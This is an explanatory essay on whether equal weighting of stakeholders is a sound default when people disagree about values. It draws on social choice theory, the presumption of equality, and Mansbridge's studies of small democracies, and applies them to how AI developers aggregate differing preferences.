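# Equal weighting of stakeholders when people disagree about what is good

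## The question and the concepts it needs

Under equal weighting, whoever makes a decision for a group gives each person's preferences the same weight. Elections with one vote per adult work this way, and so do most committees. Social choice theory, the study of how groups get from many individual opinions to one decision, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about voting in eighteenth-century France. Equal weights are so familiar that people often propose them without argument when a group disagrees about what is good. Whether they are a sound default in such cases depends on what is weighted equally and what kind of disagreement the group has.

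Developers of AI systems face this question in practice. The same language model may answer a devout parent, a fifteen-year-old, a nurse and a crime novelist, who would not agree on how it should discuss sex, drugs or murder. Because the developer trains one model for all of them, the system ends up with some compromise between their wishes, whether or not anyone has written it down. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that this combining of preferences usually happens implicitly or not at all. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write that training often reduces differing judgements to a single preferred answer or a single reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to raise.

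Some of the weighting is done by annotators, the people who compare a model's answers so that a developer can train on their choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two datasets of such comparisons and found that annotators implicitly put one principle above another, with little scrutiny. Publishing a statement of values doesn't remove the problem. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, the company says that it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. That may well be the better way to build a model, but the model's answers will still lean towards the parent or towards the fifteen-year-old, and an outsider cannot tell from a preference for judgment how much weight each will get.

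### The terms

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose interests or views a decision is supposed to take into account. The residents of a town are stakeholders in its water supply. Bachmann and colleagues use the word broadly to mean everyone a system affects, which can include the public as well as parties with money at risk.

A stakeholder's *weight* is the number the decision-maker multiplies that stakeholder's preferences by before combining them with the others'. At a company meeting with one vote per share, someone with 300 shares has 300 times the weight of someone with one share.

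An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking, such as majority voting or "the eldest decides". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes a vote for the first of two options as v = 1 and a vote for the second as v = −1. Weighted majority rule gives each voter a weight w and picks the first option if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ is above zero, picks the second if it is below zero, and declares a tie if it is zero. If all the weights are the same positive number, this is ordinary majority rule. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is a dictatorship. Other rules use people's utilities, such as the sum of utilities, which the economist John Harsanyi defended.

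*Utility* is a number for how good an option is for a person, or how strongly the person prefers it. A day's water might have a utility of 10 for a farmer in a drought and 1 for the owner of a lawn. What is good for a person can differ from what they prefer, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats this as a serious obstacle to simply adding up what people want. People sometimes prefer things that harm them. Some of their preferences are about how other people should live, and a few are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had little all her life may have learned to want little. Equal weights on stated wishes would then give such people the least.

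A rule has *anonymity* if its result stays the same when people swap preferences with one another. For example, the result doesn't change if a landlord and a tenant exchange ballots. A rule that gives people unequal voting weights is not anonymous. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is the right requirement for an AI system. An anonymous rule cannot give more consideration to the people whom the system affects most. A system that ignores all its stakeholders also meets the requirement, since swapping inputs that have no effect changes nothing. They would rather look for a property that guarantees each stakeholder some real influence.

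### Stakeholders as voters

Bachmann and colleagues use these terms in a small model. An AI system f receives an input X and produces an output Y. Each of n stakeholders also supplies a statement of preferences, P₁ to Pₙ, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y. For a fixed input, the stakeholders act as voters and the possible outputs are the candidates. Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find a university programme. The educational authorities want it to cover public and private institutions alike, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight educational institutions each want it to feature their own agenda prominently.

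The list of stakeholders deliberately omits the company that builds the chatbot. The company chooses f, which gives it options that no voter has. Omitting it seems right as modelling, because an official who can rewrite the counting rule is not usefully described as one more voter. But the company's sole control over f limits what equal weighting of stakeholders inside f can achieve.

The example also shows that the result of equal weighting depends heavily on how the stakeholders are listed. If all ten entries get the same weight, the institutions hold eight tenths of the total, the parents' associations one tenth, and the students nothing, because their words enter only as X. Bachmann and colleagues don't propose this weighting. They expect the weights of stakeholder groups to vary from one stage of development to the next, and they leave open who the stakeholders are.

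### Equal say, equal consideration, equal results

People who call for equal weighting may mean any of three things. They may want everyone to have an equal say in the procedure, as with one vote each. They may want equal consideration of interests, so that a gain or loss of a given size counts the same no matter whose it is. Or they may want equal results, with everyone ending up equally well off.

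An invented household shows how far apart these are. Ana, Ben and Chloe share a cook who makes one dish a night for all three, either a meat stew or lentils. A stew night is worth 1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Meat makes Chloe ill, and a lentil night is worth 5 to her. Every other combination is worth 0. Over thirty nights:

| What is equal | Menu | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, majority decides nightly | 30 stew | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
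| Each unit of utility counts the same, largest sum wins | 30 lentils | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Everyone ends with the same utility | 25 stew, 5 lentils | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The vote is anonymous, and Chloe loses it thirty times. Once two of the three voters agree, the third can't change the outcome, so equal say produces a permanent loser when the split is stable. Adding up utilities helps Chloe, but Ana and Ben then get nothing, so equal consideration doesn't bring equal results either. Other menus are possible. Bachmann and colleagues discuss proportionality as a test for long runs of decisions. Under this test, a group should be able to influence at least the same share of the decisions as its share of the stakeholders. Chloe is one person in three, so she would get ten nights.

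If lentils had been worth only 1 to Chloe, voting and adding would both have chosen stew. The standard proof that majority rule maximises total utility assumes equal *stakes* like these, where a person's stake is how much they stand to gain or lose from a decision. A defender of plain voting can reply that the cook only has to count ballots, whereas adding requires someone to establish that Chloe's 5 and Ana's 1 are on the same scale. Arrow, the economist who shaped the modern theory, held that comparing utilities between people had no meaning. Many later theorists, including Amartya Sen, thought that social decisions required such comparisons.

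The same difficulty arises for groups as for individuals. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal weight facing a question with two answers. In one group 80% choose the first answer, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps these two figures still reproduces the even split across the whole population, so its error at that level is zero even though it misrepresents both groups.

### Who gets the water, and whether animals may be eaten

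In a *conflict of interests*, what is better for one person is worse for another. Two villages that draw on one river in a dry year have such a conflict even if they share every moral conviction, because a litre for one is a litre less for the other. A *moral disagreement* is a difference over what is right or good, and it can occur without a conflict of interests. For example, two people who dislike the taste of meat and own no farm can disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals, though neither stands to gain or lose from the answer.

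Ballots don't show this difference. Suppose Chloe can eat meat without trouble but votes for lentils because she thinks killing animals is wrong. Her vote looks the same as before. But if she still reports a 5 in the table, it now measures how strongly she holds a view about what everyone should eat, rather than how a stew affects her. The animals have no ballot under any of the rules above. *Unveiling the Vote* distinguishes two ideals that match these cases. Voters report what they want under the preference ideal and what they think is right under the judgement ideal.

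The distinction matters because the arguments for equal weight differ between the two. For interests, a theorem by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor shows that majority rule gives each voter the highest expected utility if every voter is equally likely to favour either option and gains 1 from being on the winning side and 0 otherwise. The argument assumes that voters have equal stakes and that their votes express what they want. It does not depend on how wise they are, so a village would not earn more water by reasoning better about ethics.

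The classic argument for weighting judgements equally is Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a correct answer and each voter independently finds it with the same probability, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The result depends on the voters' competence and not on their stakes. If one of the three is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, a majority of equal votes is right 79.2% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member. If all three are right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, less often than any one of them.

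Applying this to ethics assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which is disputed, and even people who accept this seldom agree on who the 90% voter is. So equal weight in a moral dispute probably has to rest on something else, such as the lack of any accepted test of moral competence, or respect for people as equals. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that handles every possible set of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes of mind. The theorem applies equally to wants and judgements, but it doesn't justify equal weight, because it assumes from the start that voters are treated alike, a condition called anonymity. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge tied the demand for equal power to cases where interests conflict.

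Real ballots may mix the two motives. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave an example of what can result in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells with the following figures. Option A is in the interest of 40% of the voters, and option B is in the interest of the other 60%. Only a fifth of each camp believes that A serves the common good. The A camp votes by interest, which gives A 40%. The B camp votes by conscience, and a fifth of it, another 12% of the electorate, chooses A. A therefore wins with 52%, against the interest of most voters and against the moral belief of most voters, even though every ballot counts the same. Wolff's case is contrived, but the ambiguity behind it may be common. An annotator who marks one answer as better could mean that she likes it or that she thinks a model ought to answer that way.

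### Fair terms

In his paper, Gabriel argues that AI alignment should aim to find principles that people with different values can accept as fair, rather than to identify the one true moral theory and build it in. First, no current theory is likely to contain the whole truth, since each of the main candidates either has implications that almost nobody accepts or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people continue to disagree about how to live, as the political philosopher John Rawls held. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who don't accept it.

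A person who is certain of her own morality can answer that imposing the truth might be justified despite the downside. Gabriel's second reason shows that there is a downside, but not that it always outweighs the benefits, and he partly accepts this himself. He wants limits on oppressive uses of AI even where a society widely supports those uses, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier generations accepted injustices.

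Fair terms also need not mean equal weights, and someone who accepts that people are free and equal still needs a further argument for equal weighting. Gabriel starts from that premise and sketches three ways to reach principles. The first is to look for principles that different traditions already share, with human rights as the leading candidate. Rights are claims that a majority may not simply outvote, whatever the weights. The second is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they might favour the worst-off, which in a formula would mean giving the worst-off more weight. The third is to add up views or vote on principles. Only this approach raises the question of weights directly, and Gabriel notes that one person, one vote can express the value of equality.

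### What a default is

A *default* is what one does until someone shows a reason to do otherwise. For example, a criminal court acquits unless the prosecution proves its case, so the burden of proof is on the prosecution. Similarly, when equal weighting is the default, anyone who wants one stakeholder to count double must point to a difference that justifies it, and nobody has to prove that the stakeholders are alike.

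Several kinds of difference could justify unequal weights. One stakeholder may have far more at stake, as Chloe does because of her illness. One may have a stronger claim. In AI & Humanity's talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, which starts from Gabriel's paper, the speaker used a theory from the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If the question has a checkable answer, one adviser may have a better record than another. The list of stakeholders may also be badly drawn up, with eight entries for institutions and none for students. Confidence in one's own values is a much weaker reason, since people who disagree can usually offer it too.

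Someone has to judge these reasons. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same issue about the competing claims of users and society. A set of rules could sort the claims, but someone would have to set the rules, and the paper favours doing this through a fair process of public deliberation. Bachmann and colleagues also want stakeholders to settle the weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The members of such a council need weights as well. If each of them has one vote, the council is using equal weighting to decide when to depart from equal weighting. Gabriel recognises that this could lead to a regress and agrees with Sen that a perfect system is unlikely.

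## Dividing a pie when nothing distinguishes the claimants

Equal division looks most natural when people can cut up the thing they disagree about. In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) imagines three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who find a blueberry pie in a forest clearing. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Zaire is hungry and demands half. Xannon wants to compromise by averaging what all three consider fair.

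Xannon's compromise averages the divisions people propose, giving each person's opinion the same weight. The shares can still be unequal, because averaging rewards whoever asks for more than the others. If Xannon and Yancy both propose thirds and Zaire proposes to take half, Zaire gets (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3, which is 7/18, or about 39% of the pie. Asking for the whole pie would have given Zaire 5/9. A reader who commented on the dialogue noticed that the others can defend themselves by asking for as much as Zaire does. If all three claim half and leave a quarter for each of the others, each gets a third.

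Yudkowsky thinks a third each is fair even if Zaire never accepts it. If "fair" meant only "what everyone agrees is fair", the word would have no content, because people would have nothing to agree or disagree about. This explains why Zaire's refusal doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't yet explain why the fair share for each of N people is 1/N.

Other commenters gave reasons against equal slices. A bigger person may need more food. Zaire's wife may have baked the pie and left it in the forest for Zaire to find. If Zaire could split into two people, each could claim a quarter, and Zaire would own half the pie after merging again. The first two cases involve differences in need and ownership, and the third is a dispute over who counts as one claimant. Someone who favours equal slices can accept that all of this matters and still recommend them when nobody knows of any such difference.

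### The presumption of equality

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote in his essay "Equality" that "equality needs no reasons, only inequality does so". If he divides a cake equally among ten people, he does not automatically owe anyone a justification, but he must give a special reason for dividing it any other way. Philosophers call the resulting principle the *presumption of equality*. It holds that someone who must divide a good now, and who knows of no relevant difference between the claimants, should divide it equally. The principle is limited to people who must divide the good now because someone with more time could find out more about the claimants.

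The Spectator's *Liberalism and Equality* rejected Berlin's remark. It argued that where people's conditions differ widely, equal treatment seems unfair and needs defending, and it used wartime rations as an example. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a ration officer who knows that one man mines coal and another keeps accounts knows a relevant difference between them, so the presumption of equal shares doesn't apply. The disagreement is about how often people know so little about the claimants that it does apply.

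Berlin derived his remark from the principle that similar cases should be treated similarly. According to the summary of his essay in *Aristotelian Society Synopses*, that principle becomes empty if people excuse every unequal treatment by citing special circumstances. No two claimants are exactly alike, so the presumption has force only if most of the differences between them don't count.

### Why the person with less can demand a reason

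The legal scholar Peter Westen pointed out that having no reason to treat people unequally doesn't amount to having a reason to treat them equally, since there may be no reason either way. The philosopher D. E. Browne concluded that in such cases one should presume nothing. This advice is little help to someone who has to divide the pie, because leaving it uncut is also a decision. And a rule for acting under ignorance needn't rest on evidence about the case. For example, a walker who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone, even without evidence that it is. But Westen is right that equal division needs some positive justification.

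Gosepath, in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, tries to justify equal division in this case. He grants that "treat like cases alike" is not enough, because that principle applies only once someone has established that the cases are alike. He relies on two other premises. Justice requires adequate and impartial consideration of everyone's claims, which rules out arbitrary treatment, and a norm is justified only if free and equal people could rationally agree to it. Under any unequal division, someone gets less than someone else and can ask why. Since nothing distinguishes the claimants, nobody has an answer that everyone could accept. So every unequal division is unjustified, which leaves only the equal one.

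Gosepath also considers three other options when there is no reason to favor any claimant: treating all divisions as equally acceptable, drawing lots, or leaving everything with its current holders. He rejects all three because anyone left with less, such as the loser of a lottery or someone who happens to hold nothing, can still ask why she should have less than others. He makes exceptions where the people concerned have agreed to a lottery, or where the good can't be divided among everyone.

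The step about lotteries seems to me the most doubtful one to accept without further argument, so it deserves a closer look.

Someone who loses a fair draw had the same chance as the winner, which is a kind of reason that free and equal people might well accept. Gosepath has to hold that people need a justification for what they end up with, and that an equal chance is not enough. This is plausible for a pie, since a pie is easy to cut and most people would rather have a third for certain than risk getting nothing.

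Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, doubts that anyone has adequately defended the idea that equal shares are the default. Her main targets are luck egalitarians, who hold that inequalities are just if they come from people's choices but unjust if they come from luck. Many of them infer the default of equal shares from the equal moral worth of persons. But equal worth is also compatible with a winner-takes-all lottery, or with giving people what they deserve. Stark argues that if the principle behind equal shares entails them, no departure from equality can be just, and if it doesn't, it fails to show why equal shares should be the default rather than some other division.

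Stark thinks John Rawls avoids the dilemma because he makes the answer depend on circumstances. In his theory, equal shares are just unless an unequal division can make everyone better off, so the same principle can require equality in one situation and inequality in another. But she thinks Rawls still needs his social contract argument to get from equal worth to equal shares, and many people reject that argument. She also thinks equality needs a defence. People who want courts to presume innocence can give reasons for it, and egalitarians likewise owe reasons for presuming equality.

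### Equal shares as the safest guess

One such reason comes from how bad a wrong guess can be. Suppose someone must divide a pie between A and B, and A's fair share is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. Perhaps one of them did most of the baking and nobody remembers which. The divider wants to give A a share as close as possible to the fair one. The best choice depends on how she measures the error. Being off by 0.6 is twice as bad as being off by 0.3 under absolute error, and four times as bad under squared error. The table gives the expected error for three possible shares, first with even odds and then with a probability of 0.7 that A's fair share is 0.8.

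| Share given to A | Squared error, even odds | Absolute error, even odds | Squared error, 0.7 for A | Absolute error, 0.7 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.62 | 0.104 | 0.30 | 0.076 | 0.252 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.108 | 0.18 |

If a claimant's correct share is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, an equal split minimizes the expected squared error. It is off by 0.3 in either case, so its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A share of 0.8 is exactly right half the time and off by 0.6 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.36/2 = 0.18. Under absolute error, every share from 0.2 to 0.8 has the same expected error. The case for equal shares therefore depends here on the view that large errors are disproportionately bad. This is reasonable for food, since a hungry person suffers more from losing their last slice than from losing their first.

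The equal split is certain to be wrong in this example, because A deserves either 0.8 or 0.2. The argument requires only that the divider can't tell which claimant deserves more, not that the claimants are probably equal.

In *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness* (2011), Rabinowicz works this out for any number of people. He treats unfairness as a distance d(a, b), which is how unfair division a is if b is the perfectly fair one. The expected unfairness of a is the sum of d(a, b) over all the divisions b that might be fair, with each distance multiplied by the probability that b is the fair one. Information does not distinguish between the claimants if any two divisions that differ only in who gets which share are equally likely to be the fair one. Rabinowicz calls a set of divisions that differ only in this way a structure. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)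 form a structure in which one of three people deserves the whole pie.

Since all members of a structure are equally likely, the expected unfairness of a division is the sum of its average distances to the members of each structure, weighted by that structure's probability. Equal treatment therefore minimizes expected unfairness if, for every structure, no other division is closer on average to the structure's members. Rabinowicz calls this the Structure Condition. The condition is also necessary if equal treatment is to minimize expected unfairness whatever the structures' probabilities are. If another division were closer on average to the members of one structure, a divider who knew only that the fair division lay in that structure should choose that other division.

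The condition holds for the usual distances between divisions of a cake. Suppose that one of the three people in the forest baked the pie and deserves all of it, but nobody knows who. In straight-line distance, equal thirds are 0.82 away from the fair division whoever the baker was. Giving Xannon the whole pie is exactly right with probability 1/3 and 1.41 away with probability 2/3, for an average of 0.94. With two claimants, though, all the distances Rabinowicz considers for cakes are multiples of the absolute error, so an equal split only ties with its rivals in the example of A and B. His other argument, that equal treatment also minimises the worst possible unfairness, breaks the tie. The equal split is never off by more than 0.3, whereas a share of 0.8 may be off by 0.6.

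An older defence of presumptions compares how bad two kinds of mistake are. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. Louis Katzner applied this to equality and asked whether we would rather see similar people treated differently or different people treated similarly. Rabinowicz's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because in his model a given distance is equally unfair in both directions. Equal treatment does well in that model because it lies in the middle.

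Sometimes no equal division is acceptable. Rabinowicz imagines two deserving candidates and two scholarships, one better than the other. Nobody knows which candidate is stronger. The only equal treatment is to give neither anything, which is worse than giving the better scholarship to the weaker candidate. Rabinowicz would toss a coin, but he denies that this is as good as equal treatment, because the outcome is still unequal.

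Equal division can also stop being the middle option when people don't know which standard to apply, which is the situation Westen thought the presumption was meant for. Suppose the claimants are equally needy but A did all the work. If need is the right standard, each should get half, and if work is the right standard, A should get everything. If the two standards are equally likely to be right, splitting the pie equally and giving it all to A have the same expected error, and the division with the lowest expected squared error gives A three quarters of the pie. Equal shares are best again if a third standard, just as likely as work, would give everything to B. So doubt about the right standard supports equal division only when some of the candidate standards favor A and others favor B.

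This also bears on Stark's dilemma. The aim of minimising expected unfairness can require equal shares when information is missing and unequal shares when it becomes available, so it allows departures from equality much as Rawls does. However, it assumes that some division is fair and that we can be wrong about which one it is.

### How much evidence is enough

In the last two columns of the table, the divider has learned something that gives a probability of 0.7 that A should get 0.8 and a probability of 0.3 that A should get 0.2. Under squared error, the best share for A is the average weighted by these probabilities, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Under absolute error it is 0.8, and would be even if the probability of 0.8 were only 0.51. Under both measures, the equal split stops being the best guess as soon as the odds are uneven, but under squared error weak evidence changes the best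 share only a little.

Gosepath sets a higher standard, comparing the presumption of equality with a criminal trial and requiring reasons for unequal shares that everyone concerned could accept. The comparison is hard to sustain. Criminal courts can justify their high standard by the special harm of punishing the innocent, but a divider who gives A too little gives B too much by the same amount. If she insists on near certainty before departing from equal shares, she will sometimes choose a division she believes is less fair than another available to her. At a probability of 0.7, she accepts an expected squared error of 0.09 when she could have had 0.076. When the evidence is strong, this is worthwhile only if she values equality quite highly for its own sake.

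There are practical reasons for some caution. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt observed that people usually resent getting less than someone they consider their equal more than they resent getting the same as someone less deserving. Claimants also tend to overrate their own case, and if weak evidence can earn a bigger slice, everyone will offer some. These are good reasons to discount Zaire's claims about being hungry, but much weaker reasons to ignore a stranger who saw who baked the pie.

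### From slices to influence

Yudkowsky writes in the comments that he is answering people who ask to whom an AI should be friendly, and who gets to decide what "friendly" means. He has also proposed that an AI act on the extrapolated wishes of all living people. In such cases people would be dividing influence over a decision rather than a pie. Gosepath counts rights and authority among the goods that the presumption covers, so on his view everyone should have an equal share of these too unless someone can justify a difference.

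Part of the argument from ignorance also applies to voting. Suppose that one of three voters ought to have three fifths of the weight and the others one fifth each, but nobody knows which voter it is, and how people vote gives no clue. When two vote for one option and the third for the other, the voter who should have more weight is in the majority two times out of three. Majority rule with equal votes therefore reaches the right result that often, while siding with the lone voter would do so only one time in three. Equal votes are the best guess here, much as equal thirds were for the pie.

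Equal votes don't guarantee equal results. Dividing a pie equally gives everyone something, but a single policy binds everyone, and a person who loses the vote may get nothing she wanted. Some policies, such as speed limits, allow a compromise. Others don't, or the compromise is worse than either side's preference. If a parent wants an assistant to refuse a teenager's questions about drugs and a nurse wants it to answer them fully, a vague half-answer may serve neither. This case is closer to the scholarships than to the pie. Taking turns can help when a decision comes up often, as it does for the household with the shared cook. For a decision made once, the closest equivalent to an equal slice may be an equal chance of getting one's way.

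The ignorance that the presumption requires is also less common in these cases. People who argue about a policy usually know a good deal about who it will burden, and the ill member of that household can say that meat makes her ill. In Harsanyi's argument for equal weights, by contrast, people choose as if they did not know who they would turn out to be, so the argument can apply even when the facts about everyone are known.

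Finally, everyone in the forest wants more pie for themselves. Their dispute is a conflict of interests, and each slice makes up for part of what its owner would otherwise lose. A moral disagreement can be different. Someone who thinks killing animals is wrong would not feel she had received her fair share if a town banned half of the killing. She may still want an equal vote, but she needs a different argument for it because she isn't claiming a share for herself.

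## A town meeting and a crisis centre: Mansbridge on when power must be equal

One argument for an equal vote is that people need it to defend themselves. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge traces this argument to 1647, when Colonel Rainborough implied in the English army's debates at Putney that the poor needed an equal vote to defend themselves from the rich. If votes are for self-defence, people need equal votes only where their interests conflict. Mansbridge had already reached this conclusion in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1983), a study of two small democracies first published in 1980.

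### Selby and Helpline

In the late 1960s Mansbridge belonged to several small groups whose members tried to govern themselves as equals. Quarrels over equality left each group in disarray. Her friends mostly blamed warped personalities and the capitalist society that had produced them. She thought they were partly right but suspected that some inequality would appear in any society. She looked for the most successful groups of this kind to test the idea.

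Mansbridge studied a Vermont town with 350 adult residents, which she calls Selby, and an urban crisis centre, which she calls Helpline. Helpline's 41 paid employees had deposed its founding elite and ran the centre in an extremely egalitarian way. She observed both groups at work, read their documents, gave out questionnaires and interviewed more than a hundred members.

Neither group had equal power in practice. Selby governed itself through a town meeting, but people from the village centre attended more often than people from outlying areas, and attendance also varied with age, class, education and length of residence. Women attended about as often as men but spoke much less. At Helpline, staff with working-class backgrounds had less confidence in their verbal skills, and both they and their colleagues thought they had less power. According to a profile of Mansbridge's work, *Jane J.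 Mansbridge*, participation in representative democracies is unequal along much the same lines. Two cases can't show how common this is in small groups, but because she had picked groups that were working well, it is hard to attribute their inequalities to incompetence or bad faith.

Mansbridge's main idea came from an exercise at Helpline. She gave each member slips of paper with everyone's names and asked them to place the slips on a diagram of concentric circles, with the most powerful people in the middle. All but one put their colleagues at different distances from the centre. She then asked whether this inequality troubled them. To her surprise and theirs, it didn't. When she pressed them for a reason, they said they all shared the same commitments and trusted one another to do what was best for the organisation.

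This answer is somewhat suspect, because people in small groups often fear open conflict. Groups that usually decide by consensus develop norms that make it hard even to suggest that members' interests differ. A group that won't acknowledge a conflict can't settle it by bargaining, taking turns or voting. Either nothing changes, which suits those content with things as they are, or the minority gives way and nobody records that it lost.

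### Adversary and unitary democracy

Mansbridge calls the system that most people learn about at school *adversary democracy*. It is based on the assumption that people's interests conflict, so they decide by majority vote and every vote counts equally. In *unitary democracy*, people assume that they have a common interest and talk face to face until they agree on the best answer. They are equal as friends are, through mutual respect, though some may have more influence than others. Her examples include the councils of hunter-gatherer bands, where adult men meet as equals but may listen more closely to a good hunter with sound judgment. Real groups mix the two forms.

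Her argument about when power must be equal has five steps:

1. If interests conflict and nobody's interests rank above anyone else's, each person's interests deserve equal protection.
2. People tend to use power to protect their own interests, so people with less power get less protection.
3. Where interests conflict, equal protection therefore requires equal power, and in a large group this usually means one vote each.
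4. Where interests coincide, a powerful member who protects herself also protects everyone else.
5. Equal power is then unnecessary for protection, so its value depends on how far interests conflict.

The first step resembles the presumption of equality, except that it concerns protection rather than shares of a good. Mansbridge adds that equal power can also help maintain equal respect in a community and help people grow by giving them responsibility. However, a group can also show respect by breaking down differences in status, and it can give everyone a chance to take on political responsibility without giving them equal power. She therefore wants groups to reserve their efforts to equalise power for cases where interests conflict most, where members have no other source of respect, or where they are stagnating for lack of responsibility. Some of the groups she had belonged to would not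 give any leader power, even when their common interests called for it, because members had learned elsewhere to fear leaders.

The same group may need equal power for one decision and not for another. Suppose Helpline let its most experienced member decide how to answer difficult calls and who works on Christmas night. Everyone wants callers to get good help, so her power over the calls endangers nobody's interests. But she and her colleagues would probably all rather spend Christmas at home, so their interests conflict over who works that night. They could miss this conflict if they all sincerely believed that both of her decisions were best for the centre. Mansbridge recognises this danger in her later work, which describes workers who think their interests match their employer's until they learn otherwise through discussion.

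The trust at Helpline did not prove that its members had common interests. A group that doesn't know how far its members' interests coincide has to choose which mistake to risk. If it wrongly assumes a conflict, it holds unnecessary votes and may overrule its best-informed members. Wrongly assuming that interests coincide takes protection away from weaker members, perhaps without their noticing. This second mistake is usually harder to correct, because people with little power are badly placed to get more. So even someone who agrees with Mansbridge that equal power has only conditional value has a reason to make equal votes the default when interests are unclear.

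### Sixty against forty

Mansbridge herself points out that equal votes may also fail to protect interests equally. Suppose 100 people must decide ten yes-or-no questions, each equally important to everyone, and the same 60 people always vote against the other 40. With one vote each, the majority wins all ten questions. Dividing the wins in proportion to their numbers would give the majority six and the minority four. The table compares these results with two other possibilities.

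| How the group decides | Wins for each of the 60 | Wins for each of the 40 | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, same camps every time | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Proportional split, same camps every time | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Majority vote, new camps at random each time | 6 on average | 6 on average | 6 |
| Each camp decides for itself | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Majority rule produces more wins in total than the proportional split, because it satisfies sixty people every time. Someone who cares only about the total would accept a result of ten to nil. The forty have little reason to accept it, because they would have got the same results without their equal votes.

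The third row shows why majority rule is still often tolerable. If chance picked a new majority of sixty for each of the ten questions, everyone would win six on average, and a given person's risk of losing all ten would be about 1 in 9,500. Real coalitions don't form at random, but people who disagree about schools may be allies on roads. Mansbridge argues that people choosing a rule in advance might unanimously accept majority rule if divisions cut across one another like this. They would never all accept it in what she calls a segmented polity, where the divisions of class, religion and culture coincide and the same people can expect to lose almost every time. There they would insist on proportional outcomes or a consociational system, in which the main groups share power.

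Proportional outcomes still leave each of the forty with fewer wins than each of the sixty. Mansbridge notes that equal satisfaction in a segmented society would require decentralisation or secession. The two camps could perhaps run separate schools, but they can't have separate air or national defence. If some questions matter much more to one camp than to the other, people might prefer votes in proportion to what they stand to lose.

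A permanent minority is therefore an objection to majority rule more than to equal weights. The proportional rule is anonymous too.

### Desires that a vote leaves alone

Mansbridge objects more strongly that adversary democracy adds up votes without trying to change the selfish desires behind them. A resident who votes against a playground because she would rather park there doesn't have to explain herself to the children's parents, or even listen to them. Mansbridge also fears that people who often treat each other as opponents will find it harder to make one another's good their own.

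It is hard to see how a vote could avoid counting selfish desires. If the count left them out, someone would have to decide which desires were selfish, and that person would have more power than anyone else. The first step of the argument for equal votes also depends on not ranking people's interests. Any improvement in what people want probably has to happen before they vote.

Some philosophers would make this improvement by keeping self-interest out of the discussion. In his early work, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that laws should come from public reasoning about common concerns, and he regretted that politics had become bargaining between interests. Mansbridge thinks excluding self-interest would produce unfair decisions. She describes a married couple who have to choose between jobs in two cities. If they can only say "we", they might discuss what is good for the children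 or the marriage and never mention how much one of them would give up. She would have each of them say what they stand to gain and lose, and then compensate the one who loses out.

Talking openly about interests can also show that there is less conflict than people thought. Mansbridge takes an example from Mary Parker Follett, an early twentieth-century management theorist. One person in a library wants the window open because the room is hot, and another wants it shut because of the draught. They open a window in the next room, and both get what they want. A vote on whether to open the first window could not have produced this solution.

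She advises people to use discussion to find out where their interests coincide and conflict. They should then vote for the common good if they have found one, and otherwise for a fair bargain. If they can't find a fair bargain either, they may vote for their own interests under a fair rule. She calls adversary democracy a "default practice when the quest for a substantive common good fails", meaning that a group falls back on it only after trying to agree.

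### Judging what is right for others

In the examples so far, everyone has been defending their own interests. Suppose instead that a town votes on whether prison sentences are too long, and none of the voters expects to go to prison or become the victim of a crime. They disagree about what is right, but their own interests don't conflict. If one voter had ten votes, the other voters' interests would be no less protected. The prisoners are the ones who need protection, and equal power among the voters doesn't protect them. Mansbridge's argument from protection is therefore a stronger reason to give the prisoners a vote than to make the other residents' votes equal.

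Mansbridge's definition of interests might avoid this result. She counts the ideals on which people build their identities as interests, along with their material needs and wants, and reserves "self-interest" for narrow material concerns. On this definition, a convinced vegetarian and her meat-eating neighbour have conflicting interests even if neither owns a farm. But this definition also makes the first step of her argument harder to accept. Two people who both want the last apple can each admit that the other's wish is as good as their own, but people who disagree about killing animals can't easily say this about each other's convictions, because each thinks the other is mistaken.

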